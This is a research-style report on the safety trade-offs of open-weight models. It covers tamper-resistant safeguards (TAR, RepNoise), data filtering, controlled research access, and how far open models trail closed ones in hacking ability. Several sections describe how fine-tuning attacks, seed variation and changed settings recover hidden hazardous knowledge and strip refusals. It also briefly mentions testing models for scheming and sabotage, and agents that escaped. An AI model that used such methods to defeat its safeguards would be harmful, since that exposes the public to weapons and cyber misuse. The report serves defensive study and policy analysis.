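Open weights can therefore help attackers find flaws in closed models and help those models' developers fix the flaws. Zingg and colleagues warn that because attacks can transfer, openness may reduce the safety of all models. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues conclude that malicious actors may be able to use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones. They add that such flaws are harder to find through a closed model alone, because its provider can monitor and control what users do.

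They also conclude that releasing weights lets more people test a model, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will find its flaws. They describe adversarial training as effective but imperfect, and compare it to a game of cat and mouse because developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it. The success rate of attacks on safeguards has been falling but remains relatively high. They do not say whether open weights expose closed models more than they protect them.

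Gradient search seems to favor developers of closed models over attackers. An attacker has to search for inputs on another model, and those inputs may not work on the closed one. Even when they don't, the closed model's developer can learn a new search method from open research, run it on its own model with exact gradients, and train against what it finds. However, an attacker may need only one input that works, and adversarial training often fails against attacks it didn't cover. Neither argument is evidence of how often attackers have used open weights to break closed models, or of how many repairs began with open research.

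How researchers share their findings also affects the balance. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the full collection to government AI institutes in the UK and the US. They published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen and on none of the closed models. This helped developers of closed models fix weaknesses without giving attackers ready-made attacks on those models. But the published attacks work on Qwen, and people running their own copies of it have no provider to install a fix for them.

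## Safeguards built to survive tampering

The developer of an open-weight model can't fix copies that other people run, so any protection has to be in the weights on the day of release. It also has to survive retraining, which refusal training and most unlearning methods don't. Researchers have tried two stronger approaches. Tamper-resistant training aims to make a model resist later retraining, and data filtering keeps dangerous text out of the original training data. If either worked well enough, a developer could publish weights for researchers to study freely without giving attackers much they could use.

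### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR. It resembles adversarial training, except that the simulated attacker changes the model's weights instead of its input. The developer looks for weights θ that minimise

a × R(attack(θ)) + b × K(θ)

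Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after an attacker has fine-tuned them. R measures how far the harmful ability has returned, averaged over several kinds of attack. K measures the damage to the model's ordinary abilities, and a and b set the balance between R and K.

The team took a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and first used a simple unlearning method to scramble its activations on hazardous text. They then repeated the following cycle 750 times:

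1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how well the copy handles hazardous text, and calculate the gradient that would make it do worse.
3. Calculate a second gradient that keeps the original model's behaviour on harmless text close to what it was.
4. Apply both gradients to the original model and discard the copy.

Computing the second step exactly would require tracing how a change to the original weights alters all 64 steps of the attack. That may not be feasible, so TAR treats the attacker's changes as a fixed amount added to the weights.

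The choice of R mattered a lot. When the team rewarded the model for raising the attacker's loss, the loss jumped in the first few steps and then quickly fell. Rewarding uncertainty worked better. It made the attacked copy spread its probability over many possible next tokens, and the simulated attacker made little progress at any of the 64 steps.

Finally, the team tried up to 26 fine-tuning attacks on each subject, typically 500 steps long. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on multiple-choice tests of weapons-related expert knowledge, where guessing would score 25%.

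| Subject | Original model | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks (average) | Ordinary unlearning after attacks (average) | General knowledge, original → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 64.9 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 46.0 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 42.2 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

TAR held up far better than ordinary unlearning, but the model's general knowledge fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a large loss for a developer who wants people to use the model. The method was also less effective at protecting refusals. After tampering, 63.9% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that resistance varied when the attacker trained only an adapter or used unusual settings.

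### Small changes to the test

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) retested the weights that Tamirisa's team had published. It also tested RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's activations on harmful requests towards random noise. The attacks were mostly of the kinds that the original papers claimed their defences could resist.

The original RepNoise test used the attacker's training examples in the same order every time. When Qi and colleagues shuffled them, some runs made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. They also used TAR's original code to run each of three attacks on TAR five times, with different random seeds. The best run of each attack raised the biology score above 60%, close to the unprotected model's score. The original TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and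 that the third reached about 45%. Those figures fell within the range of the new results, but the results varied widely between runs, and an attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result.

Other small changes also weakened the defence:

- Ordinary settings that keep training stable at the start made the attack succeed consistently. TAR seems to have relied on disrupting the first few steps, which is the weakness its designers had tried to avoid.
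- An earlier version of the TAR model scored about 25% on the standard biology test but more than 45% when the researchers put the questions in a chat format and read the full answers. This required no change to the weights. The newer version didn't have this problem, but it reacted badly to harmless biology questions.
- Fine-tuning on text that the model was supposed to remember restored much of the knowledge it was supposed to have lost. With RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to bring back much of the harmful behaviour.

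The last result suggests that both methods hid the harmful ability without removing it, as other researchers have found with ordinary unlearning.

Qi and colleagues also object to averaging over attacks. In the version of the TAR paper they examined, 20 of the 28 biology attacks used the same data with different settings. Suppose 27 attacks leave a model at 25% and one raises it to 65%. The average is 26.4%, which makes the safeguard look successful, but an attacker needs only the one attack that worked.

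They recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a safeguard withstands, as makers of safes do. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but it doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. Later tests also found weaknesses in tamper-resistant models. In one of them, *TamperBench*, at least one attack greatly increased harmful answers from each of 21 open-weight models, five of them specially defended, with little loss of general ability.

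In their review of open-weight risks, Casper and colleagues note that inventors of defences often report that their methods withstand thousands of training examples or more, but independent testers have found that the best defences added after training last only several hundred steps of further training.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Data filtering avoids the problem of hidden knowledge because it happens before the model learns anything. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained some on the full data and others on data without text related to biological threats.

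The filter has two stages. In the first, software searched the training data for technical terms that the team had used a language model to extract from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. It set aside any document containing at least two of the terms, about 8.4% of the documents in the main part of the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier checked these documents and returned the harmless ones. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, because most documents never reached it. The team's stricter filter skipped the second stage and removed everything the word search had found, including many harmless documents.

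The standard biology test can overstate a model's knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer would score 46%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. The filtering caused no measurable loss of unrelated abilities.

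The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what safeguards added after training withstood. The main comparison was with representation rerouting, which diverts a model's activations on hazardous material. The two approaches worked about equally well before any tampering, but fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid the rerouting and had no effect on the filtered models. Since the same kind of test exposed weaknesses in TAR and RepNoise, this is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the hazardous knowledge.

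The models were small and much less capable than other open models, and the test covered harmless facts related to biological threats, not the ability to make a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a better attack might have recovered more.

Two later studies, which used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, suggest that filtering may work better in larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical tokens from documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power.

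In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with a penalty. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the medical documents they had removed, making the model worse at predicting them. They then measured how many tokens of medical research text each model had to be trained on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At about a billion weights, the model with filtering alone needed 100,000 tokens and the penalised model 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. The penalty reduced the model's ability in medicine more than in biology, but it still left the model somewhat worse at biology than filtering alone did.

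Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to train the model. It is also far less than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by learning how they are written, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested whether the model could answer questions. How resistant a model appears therefore depends heavily on the chosen measure.

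### When the prompt supplies the knowledge

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant summary, the filtered models answered well. Adding representation rerouting stopped them from using the text, but fine-tuning removed that protection. No defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with information in the prompt.

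This limits what filtering can do for models that search the web, though the limit may matter less than it seems. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone with a search tool could read the same documents without the model. The model could still help by choosing documents, explaining them and combining their contents. Human experts search their own field better than other people do, so Casper and colleagues suggest that a model without the background knowledge may also search badly. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

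### Why it did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss by reusing GPT-4o's filter for weapons-related text and cutting several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues found little sign that the biology cuts, one of the main measures, had worked. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. After training to remove refusals, the two models scored about the same on biology.

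The comparison mainly tests the halving, which was a weak intervention. If 40 documents explain a fact, removing half of them at random leaves about 20 for the model to learn from. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document and accepted the loss of many harmless ones. OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss also had a web browser, which can supply some of what filtering removes. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of filtering matter. But developers often don't publish how much data they removed, so outsiders can't easily tell why one attempt worked and another didn't.

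Filtering also works better for some abilities than others. According to Casper and colleagues, it has worked for whole fields of science or engineering but failed for some narrower scientific topics and for simple tendencies such as writing abusive text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, which a developer can remove. Abusive writing requires no special knowledge, and a model can learn it from almost any large collection of human writing.

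Cyber skills are similarly hard to remove because attackers and ordinary programmers both need to read code, notice mistakes, use software tools and keep working through a long task. Defenders need these skills too, and may have to reproduce an attack to check that their repair works. A developer could filter out hacking guides, but a strong programming model might work out much of what they contain. Filtering out programming would remove one of the main reasons people use these models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, use coding as their example of a conflict between safety and usefulness. Since gpt-oss failed cyber tasks mostly because of general weaknesses, ordinary improvements to later models would also make them better at hacking.

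### How much cost is enough

If developers can only make tampering more costly, as Casper and colleagues argue, the useful question is how much it costs, and for whom. An attacker will usually take the cheapest route to the ability they want:

effective barrier = the smaller of (cost of undoing the safeguard, cost of an equally useful alternative)

Undoing a safeguard takes computing power, data and expertise, and computing power is the smallest obstacle. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more.

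Data could cost an attacker much more. The hazardous-biology dataset used in that attack was part of a project that cost more than $200,000, including the tests. O'Brien and colleagues therefore think collecting good data might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. They had to use harmless material, and they don't know how much worse an attack would work with poorer data.

The main advantage of filtering over TAR is that an attacker has to find the missing knowledge elsewhere. The knowledge in a TAR model is only hidden, and an attacker can bring it back with harmless text that anyone can download.

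This barrier could stop a person who can fine-tune a model but knows little biology, because assembling the data requires some of the expertise they hoped to get from the model. It would do less against the well-funded attacker OpenAI imagined in its tests of gpt-oss, who could pay for the data. A state weapons programme could also pay for it, but such a programme could employ biologists and might gain little from the model anyway.

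For casual attackers, the barrier lasts only until someone else publishes a retrained copy. A safeguard that costs $50,000 to break also gives no effective protection if an equally capable model without safeguards is free. A single developer's filtering therefore protects the public only if developers of comparable models do the same, or if its model is well ahead of the others.

A safeguard that determined attackers can defeat may still prevent accidents. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on its own documents and unknowingly weaken the model's safeguards. Qi and colleagues count protection against such accidents as progress, provided nobody presents it as protection against attackers. Filtering already seems to provide this protection for biological knowledge.

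### What researchers lose

If researchers and attackers need the same operations, a safeguard that blocks one of them should hinder both groups. A model that resisted all retraining certainly would. Researchers couldn't plant flaws in it to test auditors, train it to reveal hidden abilities, or compare the effects of training it on good and bad advice. Hospitals and companies couldn't retrain it for their own work.

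No existing defence goes that far. TAR penalises the return of selected knowledge, so a researcher should still be able to train the model to flatter people, for example. But TAR also damaged the model's general abilities and its handling of harmless biology, so findings from a TAR model might not apply to ordinary ones.

Filtering the training data removes knowledge of biological weapons that people could otherwise recover from the model, but it doesn't restrict what they can do with the weights. Researchers can still retrain the model, read its activations and search for jailbreaks, as with any open-weight model. Attackers can do the same, but they won't find the missing knowledge. Attackers now lose more than researchers, because most safety research doesn't require it.

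| Safeguard | Attacker seeking weapons knowledge | Researcher studying deception | Researcher studying how to contain weapons knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to all retraining (hypothetical) | Can't recover it by retraining | Can't plant or draw out deceptive behaviour | Can't use retraining to test what the model still knows |
| TAR | Can often recover it by retraining | Can work on a less able model | Can test whether the safeguard holds |
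| Data filtering | Has to supply it | Loses little | Has no such knowledge to study |

If dangerous knowledge is filtered out of a model's training data, researchers can't use that model to test whether an unlearning method removes the knowledge, whether a probe detects its use, or whether a jailbreak draws it out. The filtered model may also be a poor guide to what happens when a model later gets the same information from the web.

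Researchers can fill part of the gap with harmless substitutes, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine. The pair also tested the common worry that a model must understand a subject before it can learn to refuse questions about it. Models trained without medical tokens learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. Earlier studies of abusive text found the opposite, which fits the distinction between knowledge and simple tendencies.

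O'Brien and colleagues published both their filtered and unfiltered models, which were weak enough to pose little risk, but kept the removed documents private. This gave researchers a large model that had never been trained on the hazardous text and an otherwise similar one that had, a pair they previously lacked. They can use the pair to check whether an unlearning method really removes knowledge and to study how the absence of that knowledge appears in a model's activations.

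People who need the missing knowledge for legitimate work lose more. A vaccine researcher could put the relevant papers in the prompt, but so could an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a closed, filtered model could connect it to a library of sensitive documents only for trusted users. A developer can't enforce that rule on downloaded copies.

Developers themselves can also misuse filtering. *Position* (2026), a paper on misusing alignment techniques, argues that methods for removing dangerous content can also suppress facts or political views. Someone who filters a public dataset could affect other developers' models without those developers knowing. Users would find such gaps hard to repair for the same reason that attackers find missing biology knowledge hard to restore.

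Another approach might preserve more of the research use. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes training a model so that knowledge of a chosen subject collects in a dedicated set of weights, which the developer can later erase. In a test that removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, this method balanced forgetting the subject and keeping other abilities better than filtering did. A developer could publish the model with those weights erased and keep the complete version on its own computers for researchers who need to study the dangerous knowledge.

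## Internal access for researchers without publishing the weights

A developer can keep its weights private and still let outsiders experiment on the model. Under controlled access, chosen users perform a fixed set of operations on a model that stays on its developer's computers. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) compares this to ordering synthetic DNA. The customer receives the DNA but not the machine that prints it, and the laboratory can screen each order.

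Shevlane separates controls on using a model from controls on changing or copying it. A developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could leave medicine out of the training data, or it could turn away users who want diagnoses. Either restriction fails if users can retrain the model or build their own version, so the developer has to control that too.

Sharing only some of the files, or sharing them with only some people, has worked badly. Microsoft researchers once published a chatbot without the code that produces its text, because they worried about offensive replies. Shevlane points out that users either got no text at all or found substitute code online and had a fully working chatbot. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) recount in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that after Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February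 2023, the full model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network.

Choosing recipients carefully may not prevent such a leak. If 500 people each have a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or 92%. Under controlled access, researchers can't leak the weights because they don't have them.

### Hosted fine-tuning

Commercial fine-tuning services already let customers retrain closed models under the developer's supervision. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examines what else researchers need, based on interviews with 12 AI researchers and a review of 66 safety papers. Of the 44 papers on aligning models or interpreting their internals, none relied solely on an API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model.

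They recommended a "research API" with more flexible fine-tuning, token probabilities, families of related models and better information about how developers trained them. Missing information about training can lead researchers to wrong conclusions. One author attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had not been trained that way.

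Researchers who can supply only data also can't choose the loss that training minimises. For example, when the Qwen team penalised activity on a Chinese-language feature, they needed a loss that included the model's activations. A developer could let researchers define their own loss, but Charnock and colleagues place this in the deepest of their three access levels.

### Activations at a distance

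Researchers can already read and alter activations on someone else's computers. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe free software for writing such experiments and a service, the National Deep Inference Fabric, that runs them on large open-weight models. An experiment takes four steps:

1. The researcher writes code on their own computer. The software records the operations without carrying them out.
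2. It sends the recorded operations to a server that has already loaded the model.
3. The server runs the model and inserts the operations at the chosen points. They can read the model's activations, calculate something from them and write new values back.
4. The server returns only the results that the researcher asked to save.

In one example, a Llama model is given the prompt "The truth is the". Setting three activations in one layer to 10 reverses the meaning of its answer, from "truth" to a word such as "lie". The system used to make this change can also calculate gradients and run training loops.

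A hosted model can be more useful than a download for researchers who lack the hardware to run it, because many of them can share one loaded copy. A model with 530 billion weights needs about a terabyte of specialised memory. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 papers on the internals of models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% still studied models that scored below 40% on a widely used knowledge test, although much stronger open-weight models were available.

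A developer could use the same design for a closed model. Each experiment arrives as a list of operations, so the developer could review it before running it, refuse to return certain values and keep the list as a record. But this would show the developer what its critics were investigating. The researchers would also have to trust that the server had run the right model and returned the real activations, whereas someone with the weights can check.

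### What activations and gradients give away

Bucknall and Trager left activations out of their proposed research API, partly because they are so sensitive. With full access to a model's activations, they warn, someone could approximately work out its weights. Much of what a layer does is multiply a list of inputs x by a table of weights W:

y = Wx

Suppose a layer has two weights, a and b, and calculates y = ax₁ + bx₂. If the inputs (1, 2) give 8 and the inputs (3, 1) give 9, then a + 2b = 8 and 3a + b = 9, so a = 2 and b = 3. Solving for a table of weights that takes 2,304 inputs, the length of a row in the small Gemma 2, requires 2,304 sufficiently different examples. Anyone who can see the numbers before and after each multiplication can quickly collect that many.

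Gradients can reveal even more at once. For the apple-sorting machine that only adds and subtracts, a single gradient shows how much each measurement counts, which is nearly everything about the machine. A language model's gradients are harder to interpret because each combines the effects of many weights, but Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients makes a model easier to reverse-engineer. Even token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size.

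Many experiments don't require access to the raw activations or gradients. A probe reduces thousands of activations to one score, so a server could train the probe and return only the scores. Similarly, a server could run a gradient search and return the harmful inputs without the gradients. Shevlane suggests that outsiders upload an analysis tool for the developer to run. The developer could also limit how many results each user receives.

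Internal access without published weights works best when researchers know what they are looking for. Someone exploring an unexplained behaviour may need to look through the activations before deciding what to measure. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees disagreed about how much a developer could hide while providing this access. One thought researchers could trace some of a model's internal processes without seeing exact values, while another thought any such service would reveal a lot about the model's design.

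### Working on site or in an enclave

Researchers can also visit the developer's offices, where the developer can provide the computers, supervise the visitors and check what they take away. In principle, visitors could use every operation available to the company's own staff. But being in the building doesn't guarantee that access, as the three researchers who investigated OpenAI's escaped agents found when they couldn't query the main model.

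A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data hidden even from the machine's operator. The developer could load the weights and the evaluator could load the tests without either seeing the other's material, and only agreed results would leave the enclave. But Charnock and colleagues say that such tools must become more efficient for large calculations, and that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. Researchers who work in an enclave or on site also can't keep experimenting on their own schedule.

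### The risks of deeper access

Charnock and colleagues identify two main problems with giving evaluators deeper access. The first is security. An evaluator could leak a method for bypassing a filter, or use a version of the model without refusal training to prepare a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several companies might also accidentally reveal one company's trade secrets to another. The second problem is that supervising outsiders takes staff time, and few employees may know how to do it.

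Charnock and colleagues propose remedies from other industries. Developers could give evaluators temporary accounts that expire automatically, limit each person to what their task requires, and log every file they open and operation they run. Nondisclosure agreements would protect secrets, a dedicated liaison would reduce the disruption, and common standards would save both sides from negotiating every visit. They conclude that these measures can probably contain the risks, and that developers could already offer grey-box access. Their conclusion is plausible for grey-box access, which companies have partly offered before. The case for white-box access is weaker, because it relies on analogies with other industries and on tools that still need work.

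For a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence think tank, Hurel and colleagues rated the risks of each kind of access. Google supported the project, which covered only closed models. The table shows some of their ratings, which they call indicative.

| Type of access | Model theft | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending inputs and reading outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
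| Reading internals, including weights | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Altering internals, including fine-tuning | Medium | High | High | Medium |

They consider altering internals the riskiest kind of access overall. But a researcher's changes don't affect customers if the developer makes them on a separate copy and deletes it afterwards. They also rate the theft risk of reading internals as high, assuming that the evaluator can see the weights. A service that returned only probe scores would not allow this. The design of a service may therefore matter as much as which operations it offers.

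### What outsiders received

According to Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024), neither the EU's AI Act nor the non-binding policies in the UK and the US set minimum conditions for outside researchers' access. The EU's code of practice has since added a standard of at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but it does not define "appropriate" access.

Access in 2025 fell short of that standard. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and no more than that with Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues found no leading developer that had given evaluators more than 20 business days.

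Government institutes sometimes received more than ordinary customers do. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, several versions of their safety filters, along with the filters' scores and known weaknesses. This information makes it much easier to test a safeguard. OpenAI also told METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR could use that statement to judge its own work, but had to trust that it was true.

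None of this access was white-box. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four levels of confidence in an audit and describes the top two as not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

Access programmes mostly help academics use the ordinary products. Lavinda (*After the Award*, 2026) examined the public documents of ten such programmes in September 2026. Six gave credits, two gave user accounts, one gave computing time and one gave a mixture. Researchers can run thousands of black-box tests with credits and accounts, but they don't get access to activations or gradients.

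Nine of the ten programmes stated who could apply, but six did not say how long access would last, and seven did not report how recipients used their access or what resulted. Lavinda also tracked what happened after she was awarded a 25-person workspace. Her university required a review even of free AI tools, and 18 days after requesting one, she had received only an automated receipt. This is one case, and the programmes serve scientists in general as well as safety researchers, but it shows that the number of awards is a poor measure of how many people have usable access.

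### Opening access in stages

Some developers see controlled access as a step towards publishing the weights. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by the AI company Thinking Machines, proposes widening access only as far as the evidence supports. The stages could include a monitored API, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders. If the company holds back a model, it could publish the weights later, once people have had time to strengthen their defences.

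Thinking Machines acknowledges that defenders need capable models to prepare, but says that "every expansion of access also expands who can misuse them". Expanding access in stages helps because the company can watch for misuse while it can still revoke access. But users who know the company is watching may behave better than people with private copies, so little misuse at one stage is weak evidence that the next is safe.

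The company published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, after testing them in three ways:

- **Its own tests** covered weapons-related knowledge and hacking, including whether the models could put what they knew into practice. They also covered other misuse and harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages, each paired with a harmless lookalike.
- **Four outside organisations** received early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous weapons and cyber capabilities, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage.
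- **A fine-tuning study** tried to draw out the worst the models could do.

In Thinking Machines' own tests, both models performed in line with other open-weight models. The company concluded from all three kinds of test that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what those models already posed. OpenAI made a similar comparison for gpt-oss, which has the same problem of a rising baseline. But Thinking Machines says that matching existing models is not enough, and it also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

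### Who decides, and for how long

The most serious objection to controlled access is that developers choose who scrutinizes their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* says developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses private information. Government institutes depend less on the companies, though the US centre relies on voluntary agreements with them. The UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Bucknall and Trager propose that a board independent of the company's own research decide who gets access. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* raises the possibility of governments requiring developers of widely used models to let outsiders study them.

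Shevlane replies to a broader version of this objection, that controlled access concentrates power in AI companies. He argues that publishing a model lets people use it but gives them no say in how others use it, and that only rules made by governments or other public bodies can give them that say. This is a good argument about democratic control, but it doesn't help researchers who want to check a company's claims without its permission, which they can do with published weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric falls between controlled access and publication, because an academic team runs the service and the models' developers don't choose its users. However, the service can offer these models only because their developers published the weights.

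Another objection is that few people qualify. Half of the programmes Lavinda studied restrict which types of institution can take part. Developers can admit many more people when access is shallow, and Anthropic has announced 10,000 free or discounted accounts for scientific research groups. Bucknall and Trager recommend a tiered system that gives deeper access to fewer, more trusted people. Such a system could still exclude an unknown researcher with a good idea, who could download an open-weight model instead.

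Other researchers may also be unable to repeat an experiment on a closed model. The developer may have replaced the model, or a confidentiality agreement may prevent the first team from publishing the details. OpenAI helped by publishing a list matching the models in its papers to those in its API, which one of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees called "hugely helpful". Bucknall and Trager also want developers to keep old versions available. Saved experiment files would let others rerun the same operations if the developer gave them access too. Researchers can repeat the work on an open-weight model, but that can't confirm a finding about the closed one.

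Finally, the developer can withdraw access. Shevlane considers this a major safety benefit because it lets a company stop a dangerous use it did not foresee, but it also lets a company end an embarrassing investigation. Fixed terms would help, and the 20-day standard is a first step. Hurel and colleagues also suggest contracts that protect good-faith researchers from liability. Even with these measures, a critic's access would be less secure than with a downloaded copy.

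### Selecting people instead of operations

Tamper-resistant training is meant to block an operation that attackers need. Controlled access instead lets only researchers the developer trusts perform the same operations as attackers, including training away a model's refusals. This gives researchers an advantage over attackers to the extent that the developer can tell the two groups apart.

Suppose 1,000 researchers and 10 attackers apply, and after checking them the developer admits 90% of the researchers and 10% of the attackers, or 900 researchers and one attacker. The attacker can use the model until someone notices, but can't give the other nine a copy. If the developer instead admits only 20 people it already knows, it may keep out every attacker but also loses 98% of the researchers. The evidence up to January 2026 suggests that developers had not given any outside researchers or attackers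 white-box access to closed models.

Selecting which researchers get access, like other safeguards, has less effect when a comparable open-weight model exists. It also doesn't control where the findings go. If a researcher discovers how refusal works inside a closed model and publishes it, attackers may be able to apply the idea to an open one.

Controlled access keeps a model's most dangerous uses from attackers much better than publication does, provided the weights stay secure. It could also preserve most of the research, since researchers can already fine-tune hosted models and work with activations remotely. But developers have so far given outsiders too little of this access to replace open weights in research on models' internal workings.

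## How the balance changes as models become more capable

A more capable open-weight model is more useful to both attackers and safety researchers. Attackers who have removed a model's safeguards can use all its capabilities, so their gain depends on how much more capable it is than what they already had. Most safety researchers want to understand the most capable AI systems, which are closed, so an open model helps them more the more closely it resembles those systems.

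The two gains can therefore grow at different rates:

| What happens | Attackers' gain | Safety researchers' gain |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models improve at the same pace | Grows as open models acquire dangerous abilities | Stays about the same |
| Open models catch up with closed ones | Grows sooner | Grows, because findings apply better to the leading models |
| Open models stop improving | Shrinks as defences improve | Shrinks as the leading models become less like them |

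Researchers also benefit as open models become more capable. Some behaviours, such as models recognising that they are being tested, may appear only in fairly capable models, and nobody can study them in open weights until an open model shows them. But the repeated training runs that researchers need are more expensive with larger models.

### The safety gap

*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, which the nonprofit FAR.AI published in 2025, measures how much dangerous capability a model's safeguards are holding back:

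safety gap = dangerous capability without safeguards − dangerous capability with safeguards

FAR.AI estimated the gap for Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. It tested their biochemical and cyber capabilities, how often they refused requests, and whether the altered models still wrote well. The gap widened as models got larger, and removing the safeguards substantially increased the dangerous capability that people could use.

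Attackers would gain more by removing safeguards from larger models even if safeguards worked equally well at every size. Suppose a small model without safeguards can answer 10 of 100 dangerous questions and a large one can answer 60, and that safeguards cut both to 2. Removing the safeguards then gives an attacker 8 more answers from the small model and 58 more from the large one.

A narrow gap can also be a bad sign, however, because a model without safeguards has no gap. GLM-5.2 comes close to this in cybersecurity. For *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave the model ten tasks that involved building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The model refused none of them, but it refused most of a separate set of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose. Its safeguards therefore seem to respond mainly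 to how someone describes a task. An attacker who describes the work neutrally gains little by removing them.

To estimate an attacker's gain, we therefore need to compare the model's capability without safeguards with whatever else the attacker could use.

### How far open models trail in hacking

The best recent evidence on capability comes from cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models on 70 short tasks. The tasks range from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that usually require ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

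AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks. One attack had 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimated it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. Based on both kinds of test, AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The network results are weaker evidence, as AISI acknowledges. There were few simulated networks, and none had staff or software defending it. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

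Open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could make many more attempts with the weaker model, though extra attempts don't help with a step that model cannot do.

CAISI reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2. It matched the model's cyber capabilities to those of Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and its overall capabilities to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. If those matches are right, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in cyber capabilities and six months behind overall.

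AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. GLM-5.3 soon repeated much of it. The table shows scores on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixes it. The score is the percentage of 16 milestones the model reaches across all the flaws.

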